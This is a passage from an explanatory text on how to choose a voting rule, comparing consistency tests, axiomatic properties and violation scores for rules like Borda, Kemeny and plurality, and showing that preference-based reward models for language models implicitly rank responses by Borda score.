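The method also depends on how we measure disagreement between the halves. Berker and colleagues use swap distance, but they note that for a single-winner election one could instead check whether both halves elect the same candidate. For the eleven voters, this change removes the reason for choosing veto. The winner leads by one point under each of the three rules, and one point can't be divided into a lead in both halves. No split gives the same sole winner twice under any of the rules, so the method can't choose between them. We therefore have to choose a distance before using the method, which raises many of the same questions as choosing a rule. The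 choice doesn't always matter, though. For the ALMA proposals, a distance based only on which proposals would get funding gave similar results.

Voters might change their ballots to influence which rule the method chooses. Also, if a service chooses a new rule for every survey, it can't tell whether a change in the results came from people's opinions or from the rule. Berker and colleagues suggest that an organisation could run the method once and keep the chosen rule for later use.

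### Other ways to choose

The main alternative is to choose a rule by the axioms it satisfies. Boehmer and colleagues compare Kemeny with nine scoring-based rules on eight properties. The table shows four of the ten rules and five of the properties.

| Property | Borda | Kemeny | Instant runoff | Baldwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If two groups have the same top issue, so does the combined group | yes | no | no | no |
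| A Condorcet winner comes first | no | yes | no | yes |
| Removing the last issue leaves the rest in order | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A ranking that most voters hold becomes the result | no | yes | no | no |
| Adding clones doesn't change the result | no | no | yes | no |

No rule has every property, so the choice depends on the task. A service that publishes both regional and national winners has a reason to use Borda, while one that lets anyone submit near-copies of a proposal has a reason to use instant-runoff voting. This reasoning needs no data, unlike a test of consistency, so the organisers can explain their choice before anyone votes.

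A rule that violates an axiom on only one profile in a million still fails it. Sana and colleagues therefore measure how badly a rule violates two of Arrow's conditions on actual ballots. For the first score, they remove each issue in turn, reapply the rule and measure how much the order of the remaining issues changes. The score is 1 if the order never changes and 0 if it reverses completely every time. For the second, they find the pair of issues on which the fewest voters agree with the collective ranking. The score is 1 if at least half the voters agree with the ranking of that pair. Otherwise, it is the share who agree divided by the share who don't.

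| Rule | Stability when an issue is removed | Respect for majorities |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Borda | 1 | 1 |
| Veto | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Borda, the least consistent of the three rules for the eleven voters, gets the maximum on both scores. Sana and colleagues found that it also scored highest on both in the Scottish elections and in their simulated ones. But the two scores partly overlap. When one of three issues is removed, each of these rules becomes a simple majority vote between the remaining two. The first score therefore also measures how often a rule's full ranking follows the majority, and a supporter of plurality could reject both scores for that reason.

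A third option is to choose the rule that best fits a model of voters' errors, which makes sense only if there is a true ranking to find. Berker and colleagues simulated 100 voters who each ranked 10 of 100 items, using two standard models of error. Under each model, that model's maximum likelihood rule was the most consistent and came closest to the true ranking. Someone who believes there is a true ranking but doesn't know how voters make mistakes could therefore use consistency as a guide to choosing a rule.

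An opinion service can also publish results under several rules. This takes little extra work once it has the ballots, and it shows readers which findings depend on the method. But readers can then pick whichever result they like. In a binding election, or when there is money to allocate, somebody still has to choose one rule in advance.

### A Borda count that nobody announced

Sometimes people use a rule without realising that they have chosen one. Developers of AI language models often ask people which of two responses they prefer, and then fit a *reward model*, which gives each response a number. In the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted share of people who prefer response x to response y depends on the difference between their rewards:

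1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2024 that when people really want different things, the fitted rewards r rank the responses by their Borda scores. The usual interpretation, by contrast, is that r measures the quality of a response and that disagreement is noise.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a version of the proof. Suppose people compare every pair of responses equally often. At the best fit, the predicted shares of people who prefer a response to each of its rivals have the same sum as the actual shares. That sum is the response's Borda score divided by the number of people. It is also larger for a response with a higher reward, because raising r(x) raises the predicted share against every rival. So the response with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

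This means that the response with the highest reward may not be the one that a majority ranks first. In an earlier example, 55% of voters ranked three issues yxz and 45% ranked them xzy. If these were responses from a language model, x would get the highest reward, even though most voters ranked y first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Borda as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support, which may be what the developers want. But using Borda is a choice between voting rules, and people who think of the reward as a measurement of quality may not notice that they have made it.

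The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any number. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends it to direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The ratio of each response's probability after training to its probability under the original model then follows the order of a modified Borda score, which gives more weight to rivals that the developers sample more often.

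Which response comes first can therefore depend on the sampling. In the example with 55% and 45%, x has the higher modified score only if z makes up more than a tenth of the sampled responses. Below that, y comes first, even though everyone's preferences among the three are the same.
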